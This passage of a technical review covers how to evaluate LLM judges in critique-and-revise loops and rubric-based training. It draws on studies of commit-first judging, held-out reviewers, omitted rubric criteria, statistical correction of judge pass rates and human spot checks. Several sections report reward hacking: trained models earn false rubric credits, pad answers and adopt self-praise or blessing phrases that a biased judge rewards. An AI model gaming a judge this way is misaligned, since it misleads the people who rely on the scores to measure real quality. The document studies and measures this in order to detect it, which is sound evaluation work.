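Accuracy here means the share of problems the judge solved correctly among those the candidate got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems, so its false-positive rate could not have exceeded about 7% if it had worked independently. Its actual rate was 71.9%, which shows that the candidate influenced its verdicts despite the instruction to work alone.

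The method also prevented score inflation. When Zhou used this kind of verdict as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. But accuracy stayed about the same, so the training did not teach the model to solve more problems.

These conditions were favourable because the judge solved 93% of the problems, while only about 20% of the answers it checked were right. In an ordinary loop, the critic is often no better at the task than the writer. On the coding problems, commit-first judging reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 points to 23, but raised it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

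Gozel tested the method on the code loop in which Claude Opus 4.8 had praised faulty programs. This time, Opus wrote one solution to each task before the loop started, and the loop compared every candidate with it. The table shows how many of the 96 candidates in each run scored high but failed the hidden tests.

| Task | Standard judge, two runs | Commit-first judge, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
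| Reading durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, Opus's recorded solution was correct and the problem disappeared. The run ended with programs that passed 96% of the hidden tests on average. On the duration task, Opus's solution accepted badly formed inputs that it should have rejected. That run ended at 67%, the same score as Opus's own solution, while the loop's score was 0.99. The loop had apparently reproduced the judge's mistake, and its own scores would not have revealed this.

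The success on intervals may have been partly luck, because Opus solved that task in only one of its three separate attempts. The judge uses a single solution for the whole run, so another run could have started from a wrong one. Neither Opus nor the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the duration task in three attempts.

Gozel recommends measuring beforehand how often a judge can solve the tasks. Testing both judges on all four tasks cost less than 20 pence. But this requires an answer key or hidden tests, and anyone who has those can use them to score the drafts directly. Testing the judge is mainly useful when a few tasks with known answers resemble many tasks without known answers.

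Few people are likely to use commit-first judging by default. Gozel examined the standard judge settings in eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found 24 settings where the method could apply. None used it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the candidate already in view, an instruction much like the one that had failed in Zhou's test. All nine came from one prompt that developers had copied, with its typo, from framework to framework.

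An essay has no single answer for a judge to commit to, and Zhou leaves open-ended text to future work. A judge could still use the idea for parts of a text. Before reading the library notice, for example, it could take the dates, the reason for the closure and the place for returns from the original request, then check whether the notice gives them. It could not prepare to judge the tone in the same way.

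### Did AppliedScientist's papers really improve?

A held-out judge's rising scores are often the main evidence that a loop works. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, rely on such evidence for a system that revises research papers. They took 30 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that had rejected 25 of them. An AI "scientist" changed the code, ran experiments and rewrote each paper over five rounds. In the main condition, the conference's reviews guided the first round, and an AI reviewer guided the rest.

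The AI reviewer used in the loop also scored the results, so Vats and colleagues had Stanford Reviewer, a separate AI system, score every version too. Its scores also rose. The researchers conclude that the improvements reflect "genuine gains in paper quality rather than optimization towards a single reviewer".

Their inference has four premises:

1. Stanford Reviewer's scores rose by more than chance or selection would produce.
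2. Stanford Reviewer had no influence on the revisions.
3. It would not have given higher scores to papers that merely looked better to AI reviewers.
4. Its verdicts are still accurate for papers that an AI system has revised.

**The size of the rise.** The headline figures compare each original paper with its best revision. By this measure, the loop's reviewer raised its average score from 5.37 to 6.53, and Stanford Reviewer from 5.50 to 6.15. Taking the best of five noisy scores creates a selection effect, and the published scores for ten randomly chosen papers show how much it can matter. These are the average scores from the loop's reviewer:

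| Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Best revision of each paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

The gain is 1.3 points at each paper's best revision but only 0.5 at its last. Selection may not explain the whole difference, since some earlier revisions may really have been better than the last. For Stanford Reviewer, it is unclear from the study whose scores determined the best revision. If Stanford Reviewer's own scores did, its 0.65-point gain is probably too high.

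The researchers also report that Stanford Reviewer's average score rose over successive rounds. Choosing the best revision cannot explain that rise, so its direction has reasonable support. The Stanford score was higher at the best revision for seven of the ten papers, lower for two and unchanged for one.

The premise that the judge does not influence the revisions holds in this experiment, because the AI scientist never saw Stanford Reviewer's scores or comments. It did see the score and comments from the loop's own reviewer, and could revise its writing to raise that score.

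**Features that appeal to both reviewers.** The study has the least evidence against this explanation. Even without "optimization towards a single reviewer", the revisions could have raised scores by adding things that many AI reviewers overrate. A paper with more baselines, more tables and a longer discussion of its limitations may score higher even if the new experiments contain errors. The loop's reviewer had instructions not to audit the code, and the study reports no independent check of the new experiments.

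Some changes were probably useful. The researchers count 128 of 150 criticisms of experiments, evidence and presentation as resolved, but only 2 of 18 criticisms of the idea itself. Someone could check many of these changes directly, for example by rerunning an added baseline.

**Accuracy on revised papers.** Across a large set of ICLR papers, the loop's reviewer's scores correlated with the average human rating at 0.57, and Stanford Reviewer's at 0.51. This is evidence that both measure something related to quality, but the papers were conference submissions, not papers an AI system had revised in response to AI reviews. In Zhou's experiment, judges lost most of their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones after training changed the answers. No humans rated the revised papers, so the study can't show whether something similar happened here.

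The evidence makes a real improvement more likely but does not establish it. A much better test would be to have researchers in each field blindly rate the original and final versions.

Vats and colleagues also claim that guidance from a reviewer improves papers more than self-revision with a fixed prompt. This comparison has no outside judge, because Stanford Reviewer scored only the papers from the main condition. It uses scores from the same reviewer that guided the revisions in one of the two conditions. Having Stanford Reviewer score the self-revised papers too would have taken little effort compared with producing them.

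### When the judge becomes part of the system

*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) explains how a reliable judge can become unreliable. The paper is about search engines and systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Developers use language-model judges to evaluate these systems and also as components within them, for example to rank documents or filter training data.

Dietz describes a cycle in which researchers first show that a judge agrees with people, using systems that don't contain such a judge. Other developers then build the judge into their systems, which often do get better by human standards. But when the same judge evaluates the new systems, it favours results that a judge of its kind has already selected. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from one search algorithm. That algorithm would then get a perfect score even if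 its results were bad.

The original comparison with people no longer applies to the new systems, so Dietz argues that evaluators should repeat it in every development cycle. They would need new human judgments of the current systems, and materials that a language model could not have produced by itself, such as lists of required facts. Using several judges or varying their prompts gives no lasting protection, because developers can build those into their systems too.

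Dietz's position paper contains no new experiment, so it doesn't show how quickly a judge's accuracy declines. Dietz also argues that human judgment can't become a reusable component in the same way. That is true of a new reader's opinion, but developers routinely train models to predict human choices, as Bai and colleagues did with their preference models. The recorded choices then become part of the system too, so human judgments offer protection only when they are new.

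In a text loop, the judge should be validated on the kind of drafts it will score. Agreement with readers on 100 first drafts of library notices is weak evidence of its accuracy on notices that a critic has revised five times, so the validation set should include drafts from the last round.

### Using the same judge too often

A judge outside the loop can also lose its independence. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the critic's instructions and scores the results of each with a held-out judge. The critic and reviser never see these scores, but the team keeps the version with the highest gain. Because the team used the judge's scores to choose that version, its gain on those scores is no longer an independent measure.

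Part of the problem is chance. If all 20 versions are equally good, and each measured gain has a standard error of 0.3 points, the highest gain will be too high by about 0.6 points on average. The same selection effect occurs when a loop keeps the best of several drafts, but here the team is choosing between loops. Scoring the chosen version on new requests removes this bias.

New requests don't remove the judge's bias. If the judge overrates cheerful notices, the team will tend to choose instructions that produce them. To detect this, the team needs a judge that makes different errors or has its own evidence.

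Statisticians have a partial solution to the first problem. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout for analysts who keep testing new ideas on the same reserved data. Their method reports the result from the working data unless it clearly differs from the result on the reserved data, in which case it reports the reserved-data result with random noise added. Analysts therefore learn little about the reserved items and can use them many more times. The method protects a set of test requests from overuse, but it can't correct a judge that makes the same error on every request.

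A simpler precaution is to use one judge during development and keep another for a single final test, on requests that the team has not used before. The team should also report how many versions it tried. If the team changes the loop after a disappointing final result, the final judge has become a development judge, and the next final test needs a new one. The replacement should differ substantially from the earlier judge, since Qwen3-14B had never been used in Zhou's training against the panel and still accepted 85% of the wrong answers.

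## When the rubric leaves out part of quality

A held-out judge usually applies the same rubric as the critic, so comparing their scores for each draft makes it easy to see where the critic scored too high. This comparison doesn't help if the rubric omits something readers need.

Suppose the library's rubric requires the notice to give three facts: the dates of the closure, the reason for it and the place to return books. A critic that accepts a vague promise of easy returns in place of the third has misapplied the rubric, and a more careful judge would object. Now suppose the final notice gives all three facts correctly but adds 300 words on the history of the roof and a wrong phone number. A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would still give it full marks, because no criterion covers length or other facts.

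To separate the two failures, one can split quality into the part the rubric lists and the part it omits:

inflation = (critic's gain − real gain on listed criteria) − change in omitted qualities

If the critic's score rises by 4 points while the notice gains 3 on the listed criteria and loses 2 on the omitted ones, the real gain is 1 point and the other 3 are inflation. One point of inflation comes from the critic misapplying the listed criteria, and two come from the criteria the rubric omits. A perfect judge using the same rubric would report a gain of 3, which would reveal only the point from misapplied criteria.

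Judges can misapply even explicit criteria. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of rubric scores as training rewards, reports that judges can give direct violations of such criteria very different scores. In one example, a criterion required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the answer concluded that overriding it could be justified.

Omissions are harder to see, partly because a rubric can list every relevant quality and still leave out how much each one counts. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a rubric without weights can't determine which of two answers is better. The question is about getting to campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other is brief and recommends a single option. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if coverage gets 70%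 of the weight, and loses by the same margin if brevity and decisiveness get 70%.

The researchers gave judges exact results for each criterion and told them to declare such conflicts undecided. Six open models that answered without step-by-step reasoning still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Models that reasoned first broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But when GPT-6.1 Sol judged actual texts without a rule for trade-offs, it picked a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Better reasoning helps a judge follow a rule, but the judge can't use it to determine which trade-off the rubric's author would have wanted.

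A rubric may also omit what its human users take for granted. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed most closely with human raters when a criterion described something visible in the text. The judges agreed less, and all differed from the raters in the same direction, when a criterion's meaning seemed to depend on a convention, such as comparing learners' essays with those of other learners. The researchers couldn't rule out other causes, including a general reluctance to give top marks.

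### A training judge and a reference panel

Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured both failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria. A training judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria marked as met.

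They trained the model separately with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts never affected training. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

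The researchers wanted to know how much of what the model had just learned to get credit for was false. Every 25 training steps, they had it answer the same 300 test questions in each subject and calculated an exploitation rate:

1. They found the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier.
2. Among these newly credited criteria, they found the ones that all three panel judges rejected.
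3. They divided the total weight of the rejected criteria by the total weight of all the newly credited ones.

Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three panel judges reject the criteria weighted 3 and 1, and two of the three reject the one weighted 2. Only unanimous rejections count, so the exploitation rate is (3 + 1) ÷ 10 = 40%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

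A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more false credits. If all criteria have equal weight, and 39 of 100 new credits are false at first and 39 of 60 later, the rate rises from 39% to 65% only because there are fewer real gains. The reward curves show that in the medical run with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the judge's reward kept rising, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. So the model improved by the panel's standard, but the later gains in reward were false.

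Mahmoud and colleagues regard the exploitation rate as a lower bound because it requires the panel to reject unanimously. That holds only if those rejections are right, and judge models often share errors. On a separate set of answers, the panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with expert verdicts, on a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, scored 80, so some of the false credits in its runs may be disagreements between about equally accurate judges. GPT-4o mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

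As an external check, the researchers used 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench, with physician-written rubrics and GPT-4.1 as grader. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about 19% of its gain (the paper reports 25%). The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. These results support the panel's finding that training with the weak judge stopped helping, but a HealthBench score also depends on what its rubrics include.

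The same calculation would take little work in a text loop, because after each round an outside judge or a reader would need to check only the criteria that the critic had newly credited.

### Three ways to misjudge a criterion

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence description of the cause of each false credit, and the researchers grouped the 53,447 descriptions into three types. The library examples here are illustrations, not cases from the study.

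| Type | Share of false credits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The notice must give the dates and the reason, but gives only the dates |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The notice must say that the library will reopen on 15 March, but only gives the last day of the closure |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | The notice must name the box on Mill Street, but mentions "a convenient drop-off point" |

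The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. This suggests splitting compound criteria in a text loop and requiring the critic to quote the words that justify each credit, though the study didn't test either precaution.

### When judges changed their minds without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for missing criteria by comparing the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the final model from the strong judge's medical run. The three panel models judged each pair of answers with and without the question's rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

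On 432 questions, both methods produced a winner by majority vote:

| | Without rubric: original wins | Without rubric: trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| With rubric: original wins | 51 | 8 |
| With rubric: trained model wins | 304 | 69 |

The difference between the two sets of verdicts must come from the judges' instructions. The same three models gave both sets, and random disagreement would not produce 304 reversals in one direction and 8 in the other.

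The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including things, such as facts, disclaimers or formatting, and only 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and the number of incorrect claims increased. Randomly leaving out criteria during training, as in the Rubric Dropout experiment, can't add a penalty that was never in the rubric.

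HealthBench puts more weight on avoiding faults, about 22%. On 33% of its questions where the rubric and the judges working without it each produced a clear winner, the rubric favoured the trained model and the judges favoured the original. The figure was 70% in the main test. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. These results fit the explanation, but the questions differed as well as the rubrics, and the researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

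A more serious weakness of the 78.4% figure is that the judges without the rubric still had criteria, which favoured the original model's answers over the trained model's. They were instructed to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. The result shows that the rubrics omitted qualities the researchers considered important, but it doesn't show that four out of five patients or doctors would prefer the original answers.

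### What carries over to revision in a conversation

These experiments used reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights over hundreds of steps, whereas a critique-and-revise loop changes only the text. Missing criteria cause the same problem in both, because even a judge that applies an incomplete rubric perfectly can't detect what the rubric omits.

The push towards the listed criteria also carries over to a loop, where it may act faster. On the medical questions, the panel gave the untrained model's answers 0.25 when the model saw only the question, and 0.75 when it also saw the rubric's criteria. Training never brought the model near 0.75 without the criteria. A reviser that can read the rubric, or a critique based on it, may therefore satisfy most of the criteria in its first revision. If the rubric rewards only additions, the text could become bloated just as quickly. The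 claim about bloat is a conjecture, because the 0.75 comes from fresh answers, not revisions, and nobody judged those answers without the rubric.

The growth in exploitation is much less likely to carry over. The training method generated 16 answers per question, over thousands of questions, and reinforced whatever the judge rewarded, which is an effective way to find a judge's mistakes. Three rounds of revision produce only a few versions of one text, and the model is unchanged when it starts the next text. A loop that picks the best of many drafts is closer to training, but the rise from 39% to 65% still doesn't predict how such a loop would behave.

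A reviser can also receive instructions that a numerical reward doesn't convey, such as to keep the notice under 80 words and leave correct facts alone, even if the rubric mentions neither. A loop may therefore preserve qualities that would have been lost in training.

### Isolating one bias at a time

In ordinary judging, misapplied and missing criteria occur together, and each judge has several biases. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their judge a known bias. In each run, the judge added 0.5 points to the rubric score for one irrelevant feature, which was certain words, a three-part format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise.

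The researchers recorded both parts of the reward, so they could tell when the model began to exploit the bonus. They dated this to the first step at which two measures passed set thresholds: the gap between reward and rubric score, and how common the feature was among the best-scored answers. The exact step depended on the thresholds, so they tried 12 combinations and used the step that came up most often.

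On health questions, exploitation began at step 68 for blessings and step 91 for the favoured words, but not until step 460 for self-praise. On instruction-following tasks, it began at step 116 for the favoured words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. In both sets, exploitation began earlier for features more strongly associated with good answers early in training. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so improving at the task initially discouraged it. The pattern is only suggestive, since it rests on six cases, but it is a reason to watch for habits that often accompany good writing, such as headings or a friendly closing line.

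One could run a similar test on a text loop by adding a hidden bonus for a particular feature to the critic score and counting the rounds until that feature spreads. This would show how readily the loop exploits a critic's error. But the test still uses the rubric to measure quality, so it can't reveal a criterion the rubric leaves out.

### Scoring the first and last drafts with and without the rubric

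Evaluators can check a text loop for both failures by comparing first and last drafts under three conditions. In the second and third, the judge should be a strong model that took no part in the loop.

1. The critic compares the first and last draft of each text, using the rubric.
2. The outside judge compares the same drafts, using the same rubric.
3. The outside judge compares them again in a fresh conversation, with the original request but no rubric.

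Suppose the evaluators do this for 40 library notices, showing each pair in both orders. The critic prefers the last draft for 36 notices, the outside judge with the rubric for 30, and the same judge without the rubric for 14. The drop from 36 to 30 points to misapplied criteria, and the further drop to 14 points to qualities outside the rubric. The evaluators should read the notices on which the judge's verdict changed to identify those qualities.

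Pairwise choices are safer here than scores, because a 7 given with a rubric may not mean the same as a 7 given without one. Judges without a rubric may also give nearly everything the same score. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that on questions without a rubric, six judges barely separated different writers' answers, although the answers may really have been similar.

The instructions for the third comparison should ask only which text better serves the request. If they mention brevity or accuracy, as the instructions in the medical study did, they become a second rubric. The evaluators also need to know how often the judge changes its verdict when no revision is involved. They could have it compare two independent first drafts of each notice, with and without the rubric. If the verdict changes on 10 of 40 such pairs, a similar number of changes when it compares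 first and last drafts would be unremarkable.

### Does the judge just prefer another length?

A judge without a rubric still has preferences, so a sceptic can argue that this test replaces a known standard with an unknown one. The best-known preference is for answers of a certain length. In another paper titled *Judging the Judges* (2026), about bias in judge models, judges compared answers with padded versions of the same content. Three judges favoured the padded versions, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference. Claude slightly disfavoured them, at −0.12.

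A judge model's preferences can hide a drop in quality. After training with the self-praise bonus, Wang and colleagues' model scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following checkable instructions, while a model trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers in pairs, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the pairwise judge favored the habits the model had learned.

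Length is a problem for human judges too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to three levels of quality. The lawyers ranked the document intended to be better higher 66.9% of the time when they compared documents directly, but only 54.2% of the time when they used expert-written rubrics. This gap may be weaker evidence for judging without a rubric than it appears, because the better documents were usually longer. Using comparisons in which they reversed which document was longer, the researchers estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. Removing that share from the overall result would leave about 56%, close to the rubric's result. But some of the extra length may have been useful legal detail, so removing its whole effect could overcorrect.

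The objection shows that a judge's verdict without the rubric doesn't measure true quality, but the test uses a changed verdict only to identify texts worth examining. Evaluators can then check whether length explains the change by padding some first drafts without adding information and cutting necessary facts from others. A judge that prefers the padded versions favours length for its own sake, but if it also rejects the cut versions, it can still recognise completeness. In *Judging the Judges*, the three judges that favoured padding still preferred the complete version to a shortened one at least 88% of the time.

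The evaluators can also shorten the last draft to the length of the first, keeping its facts, and repeat the comparison. If the judge without the rubric now prefers the last draft, it had preferred the first because it was shorter, and the library has to decide whether members mind the extra length. If the judge still prefers the first draft because of the wrong phone number in the last one, anyone can check the number.

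Agreement between the two verdicts is less informative than disagreement. Even if both favour the last draft, the rubric may still lack a criterion, because a judge with no rubric may miss the same problem that the rubric omits, such as an invented anecdote in a college essay.

### Looking for missing criteria before the loop starts

Evaluators can also test a rubric by trying to write a bad text that satisfies it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw, and a separate judge confirms the flaw. Another model then revises the rubric, and the system accepts the change only if the bad response now loses marks and a review finds that the other valid criteria are intact. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked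 only the capital, so the answer got full marks until the system added a criterion about the location.

Across nine sets of paired responses, the revised rubrics scored the better response higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. This is a useful improvement, although the system fixes only flaws that its own judge rates as serious. It could find that the library's rubric allows a wrong phone number, but it is less likely to find that the notice should mention the mobile library if only the members know that many of them depend on it.

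## Checking a sample of revisions with human readers

Only the library's members can say whether a notice gave them what they needed. Asking them about every revision would cost too much, so evaluators ask about a sample. Evaluators can use the answers to estimate directly how often the last draft is better than the first, or to correct the verdicts of a judge that has scored every draft.

### Setting up the comparison

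The evaluators draw texts at random from everything the loop revised, including texts that left the loop early. For each text, they take the round 0 draft and the draft the loop returned. They can then collect judgments in two ways.

In a side-by-side comparison, a reader sees the request and both drafts, and picks the draft that serves the request better. The drafts appear in random order, and nothing on the page shows which one is the revision. Each reader compares only one pair of drafts per text, because someone who has compared rounds 0 and 1 of a notice will already know the round 0 draft when comparing rounds 0 and 3.

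With separate scoring, different readers score a text's first and last drafts, so nobody sees both. Pan and colleagues' essay raters worked this way. The evaluators still calculate the gain for each text by subtracting its first score from its last, which removes the effect of an easy or difficult topic.

Whether readers see both versions side by side or only one affects which faults they find. Readers comparing two notices will quickly see that one doesn't mention the roof, an omission they may never notice if they read that one alone. Side-by-side reading also makes layout more noticeable. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), who used it to test revised financial briefs in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, warn that it may draw attention to structure and discourage close reading of the content. Separate reading is closer to how members receive a notice, so it is the better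 test of whether they understand it.

Readers may also recognise a model's revision by its dashes or headings, even without a label. Asking them at the end which draft they thought was the revision will show how often they could tell.

### How many pairs a check needs

If revision makes no difference, readers will prefer the last draft in about half of the pairs. Evaluators usually want a test that reports a preference only 5% of the time when there is none (the 5% level) and detects a real one 80% of the time (80% power). If the true share of readers who prefer the last draft is p, the number of pairs they need is roughly:

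pairs = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5))²

The 0.98 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives about 780 pairs for a 55% preference, 195 for 60% and 85 for 65%. Halving the preference's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. The formula is approximate, and an exact test needs slightly more pairs, about 90 for a 65% preference.

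A sample of 40 notices can reliably detect only a preference of about 72% or more. If readers prefer the last draft in 23 of 40 pairs, the result is compatible with no improvement, but also with a preference of 60% or 70%.

Separate scores need a different calculation:

texts = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the score difference ÷ gain to detect)²

If each score has a standard deviation of 2 points and the two scores vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Detecting a half-point gain then takes about 250 texts, with two readers for each.

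### Reading more of the disputed drafts

Evaluators can learn more from a small sample by including extra cases where the critic and an outside judge disagree. Suppose a loop revises 1,000 notices, and the critic rates the last draft of each above the first. An outside judge agrees on 800 and rates the first draft higher on the other 200. A random sample of 100 notices, each with its first and last drafts as a pair, would contain about 80 pairs on which the two agree and 20 on which they disagree. The evaluators instead take 50 of each.

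Readers prefer the last draft in 35 of the 50 agreed pairs and in 15 of the 50 disputed ones. The raw total, 50 out of 100, understates their preference because disputed pairs make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the notices. Each agreed pair in the sample represents 800 ÷ 50 = 16 notices, and each disputed pair represents 200 ÷ 50 = 4. The weighted share is therefore (35 × 16 + 15 × 4) ÷ 1,000, or 62%.

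The extra disputed pairs make this overall figure slightly less precise. Its 95% interval extends about 10.5 points on either side, compared with 9.5 for a simple random sample of the same size. But the evaluators can check 50 disputed pairs for the critic's mistakes instead of about 20.

Readers still need to check the pairs of drafts on which the critic and the outside judge agreed, because judges often make the same errors. By the weighted estimate, readers would prefer the first draft of 380 notices, and the critic and the outside judge agreed on 240 of those.

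Komarla and Szymanski (2026), in *MERCI Cards*, similarly recommend dividing the work by criterion, with experts concentrating on the criteria where their scores differ most from a judge's and the judge taking over where the scores match. They applied this to a system that drafts reports on racial disparities in criminal sentencing. Experts revised the system's instructions and background material between versions, so it isn't a pure critique-and-revise loop.

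From the first version to the second, the judge's average score rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the experts' rose by 0.10. The final averages were close, at 0.92 and 0.88, so comparing only those would not have shown that the judge's score rose about twice as much. On three criteria about sample size, the judge's scores rose by about 0.5 and the experts' by about 0.2.

However, the three experts hardly agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Komarla and Szymanski blamed an ambiguous rubric and decided not to rely on the human scores. They also say the first version had no human review, so it is unclear where the earlier human scores came from.

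### Correcting a judge's pass rate from labelled drafts

A spot check can also make a judge's verdicts on the remaining drafts more useful. Human readers label a sample of drafts as good or bad, and the evaluators compare those labels with the judge's verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, then correct the judge's pass rate with this formula:

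true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The true rate is the share of all drafts that people would label good. Sensitivity is the judge's true-positive rate, and specificity is 1 minus its false-positive rate, so this is Rogan and Gladen's correction in different terms. Lee and colleagues add a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the labels. Leaving out their small adjustments for short samples, the variance of the corrected rate is:

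variance = (A + B + C) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

- **A** = pass rate × (1 − pass rate) ÷ number of drafts the judge scored
- **B** = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of bad drafts with labels
- **C** = true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of good drafts with labels

In the earlier example, the loop's pass rate rose from 0.60 to 0.80 although no answer improved. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 drafts in each round with a constant sensitivity of 0.9, and each set of labels covers 100 good drafts and 100 bad ones.

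| Drafts | Pass rate | Source of labels | Specificity | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 0.60 | Round 0 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Last round | 0.80 | Round 0 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.93 |
| Last round | 0.80 | Last round | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.80 |

With labels from round 0 alone, the interval for the last round excludes the true value of 0.50. It allows for the uncertainty in the labels but not for the change in the judge's error rates.

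New human labels from the last round show no rise in quality, but the uncertainty interval is very wide because the judge now accepts 90% of good drafts and 70% of bad ones.

### Labels from one set of drafts applied to another

In simulations, Lee and colleagues kept the true share of good drafts at 0.5 in the test set and varied it from 0.25 to 0.75 in the labelled set. The formula stayed accurate, while three other methods of using the labels gave biased estimates. The formula can therefore be used when a loop really improves drafts, as long as the judge still accepts the same share of good drafts and the same share of bad ones.

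*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests what happens when a judge grades one model's answers less accurately than another's. The same problem would arise in comparing two rounds of revision. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but two judge models were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals in brackets.

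| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw pass rates | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Correction with shared labels | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Correction with separate labels for each model | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to +0.346) |

Correcting both models with shared labels produced a larger error than not correcting them, and both intervals put the wrong model clearly ahead. Using separate labels removed this false confidence but left the intervals too wide to be useful.

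The paper recommends checking the formula's divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, for each model. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. For Gemma's biology answers, the values were 0.09 and 0.18. The 0.2 in the last round of the loop example is similarly low, which is a warning that the judge may barely distinguish good answers from bad ones.

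Passing this check isn't enough to justify sharing labels. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judges' quality didn't clearly differ from one model to the other. Yet the correction with shared labels put Gemma 9 and 6 points behind, and both intervals excluded zero.

Evaluators therefore need separate human labels for each round they use to report a gain. To compare first and last drafts, they need a labelled sample of each.

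### When counting the labels works better

Evaluators who have a random sample of human labels from the last round may not need the judge. In the example, they could calculate the share of 200 random drafts that people had labelled good. The 95% interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.57, much narrower than the corrected judge's interval of 0.20 to 0.80.

Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. By their formula, a judge that can score unlimited drafts and is equally accurate on good and bad ones must be right more than about 85% of the time before the correction can beat a simple count of the same number of human labels. Just above that level, the correction helps only if about half of the drafts are good.

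None of seven judges reached the required accuracy on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies. The small model GPT-4.1-mini reached it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge is accurate enough depends partly on the task.

A method called PPI++ combines both sources without dividing by a small number:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all drafts − judge's pass rate in the sample)

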